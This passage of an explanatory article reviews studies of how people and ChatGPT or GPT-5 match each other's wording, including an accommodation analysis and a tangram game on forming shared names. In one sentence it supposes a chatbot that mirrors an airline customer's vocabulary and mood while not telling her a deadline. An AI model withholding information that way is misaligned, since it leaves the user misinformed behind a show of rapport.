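| Giving the other party room | 0.204 | 0.416 | 0.402 | 0.405 |

The coefficients look large because they describe a change from no markers to nothing but markers, on a logarithmic scale. Realistic changes have tiny effects. Even so, softening was associated with more accommodation between people, but with less when ChatGPT did it. Mitiaeva and Xiao suggest that hedges and apologies from a machine may not work as social signals the way they do between people.

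The measure may explain part of this reversal, because hedges and apologies count both as softening and as rapport markers. If ChatGPT hedges and the user's next message contains no rapport markers, their similarity on that part of the measure is close to zero, whereas it is 1 if neither uses any. A user who types "now make it shorter" may be happy with the conversation but will lower the score.

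The conversations also differed in ways other than whether a machine took part. The pairs of people chatted as equals about subjects they had been given reading material on, while ChatGPT's users mostly asked an assistant for things. ChatGPT's turns averaged 1,008 words, compared with 63 for the corresponding human speaker. The researchers compared speakers within each collection and found that the effects kept the same direction after checks for length and changes of topic. They acknowledge that these checks can't remove every difference. The only assistant they studied was ChatGPT, with models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 Mini, so other companies' models and newer ones may behave differently.

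Accommodation fell early in both kinds of conversation, then levelled off between people but kept falling with ChatGPT. This could mean that people settle into a shared way of talking and ChatGPT does not, though a user who makes one unrelated request after another might produce the same pattern. A high accommodation score also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a chatbot could copy the airline customer's vocabulary and mood perfectly without telling her the deadline.

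### Agreeing on what to call things

A controlled experiment gives better evidence, because everyone has the same task. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners describe tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. People often begin with a long description of a figure and end up with a short name such as "the ice skater". One partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it from a grid of ten. After each turn, they learned whether the choice was right and swapped roles. They went through all ten figures five times.

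Some pairs were two people, some were two copies of GPT-5, and some were a person and GPT-5. The researchers did not tell the people which kind of partner they had.

| Pair | Correct in first set of ten | Correct in last set of ten | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

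Pairs of people cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies hardly shortened theirs, but they reused more of each other's words than people did and became almost perfect at the task. They mostly described shapes and positions. Only 5 per cent of their descriptions relied mainly on an analogy, compared with 68 per cent between people. When a person was paired with GPT-5, the person often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not take up.

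GPT-5 also seemed not to adjust its wording based on whether its human partner had understood. In every other pairing, the describer stayed closer to the previous wording when it had worked. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, earlier success made no clear difference to how closely it did so.

In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Its messages were then about as long as people's, and it kept more of the wording that had worked. Mixed pairs improved slightly, but they still made more mistakes than pairs of people and shared fewer words. Copies of GPT-5 with these instructions did very well with each other. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues suggest that forming a convention depends on the pair, because partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can agree on what to call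 them.

The people did not reliably notice what was missing. With the new instructions, 59 per cent took GPT-5 for a person, about what guessing would produce. A user may therefore assume that a chatbot understands a phrase as she does just because it uses the phrase fluently.

One model and one game are too little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that people's interactions with language models will lack the common ground that human conversations develop. Tangrams suit this research because they have no standard names, while the airline and its customer already have words for a deadline and a fee. The problem is more likely to affect people who invent shorthand as they work, such as a programmer who calls part of a program "the messy bit" and expects the chatbot to remember which part she means. Results also vary between games. In a similar study with pictures of baskets, which Jones,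 Lombardi and colleagues cite, even pairs of models failed to form conventions.

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes a way to train language models on examples of people developing conventions. The training improved the models significantly, but they still fell short of people. People shorten their descriptions partly to save effort, whereas the models only learned to reproduce the pattern. A chatbot could also check a new name when the user first introduces it, as the woman did when she asked "Have a car?" before answering. Neither experiment tested whether that would help.
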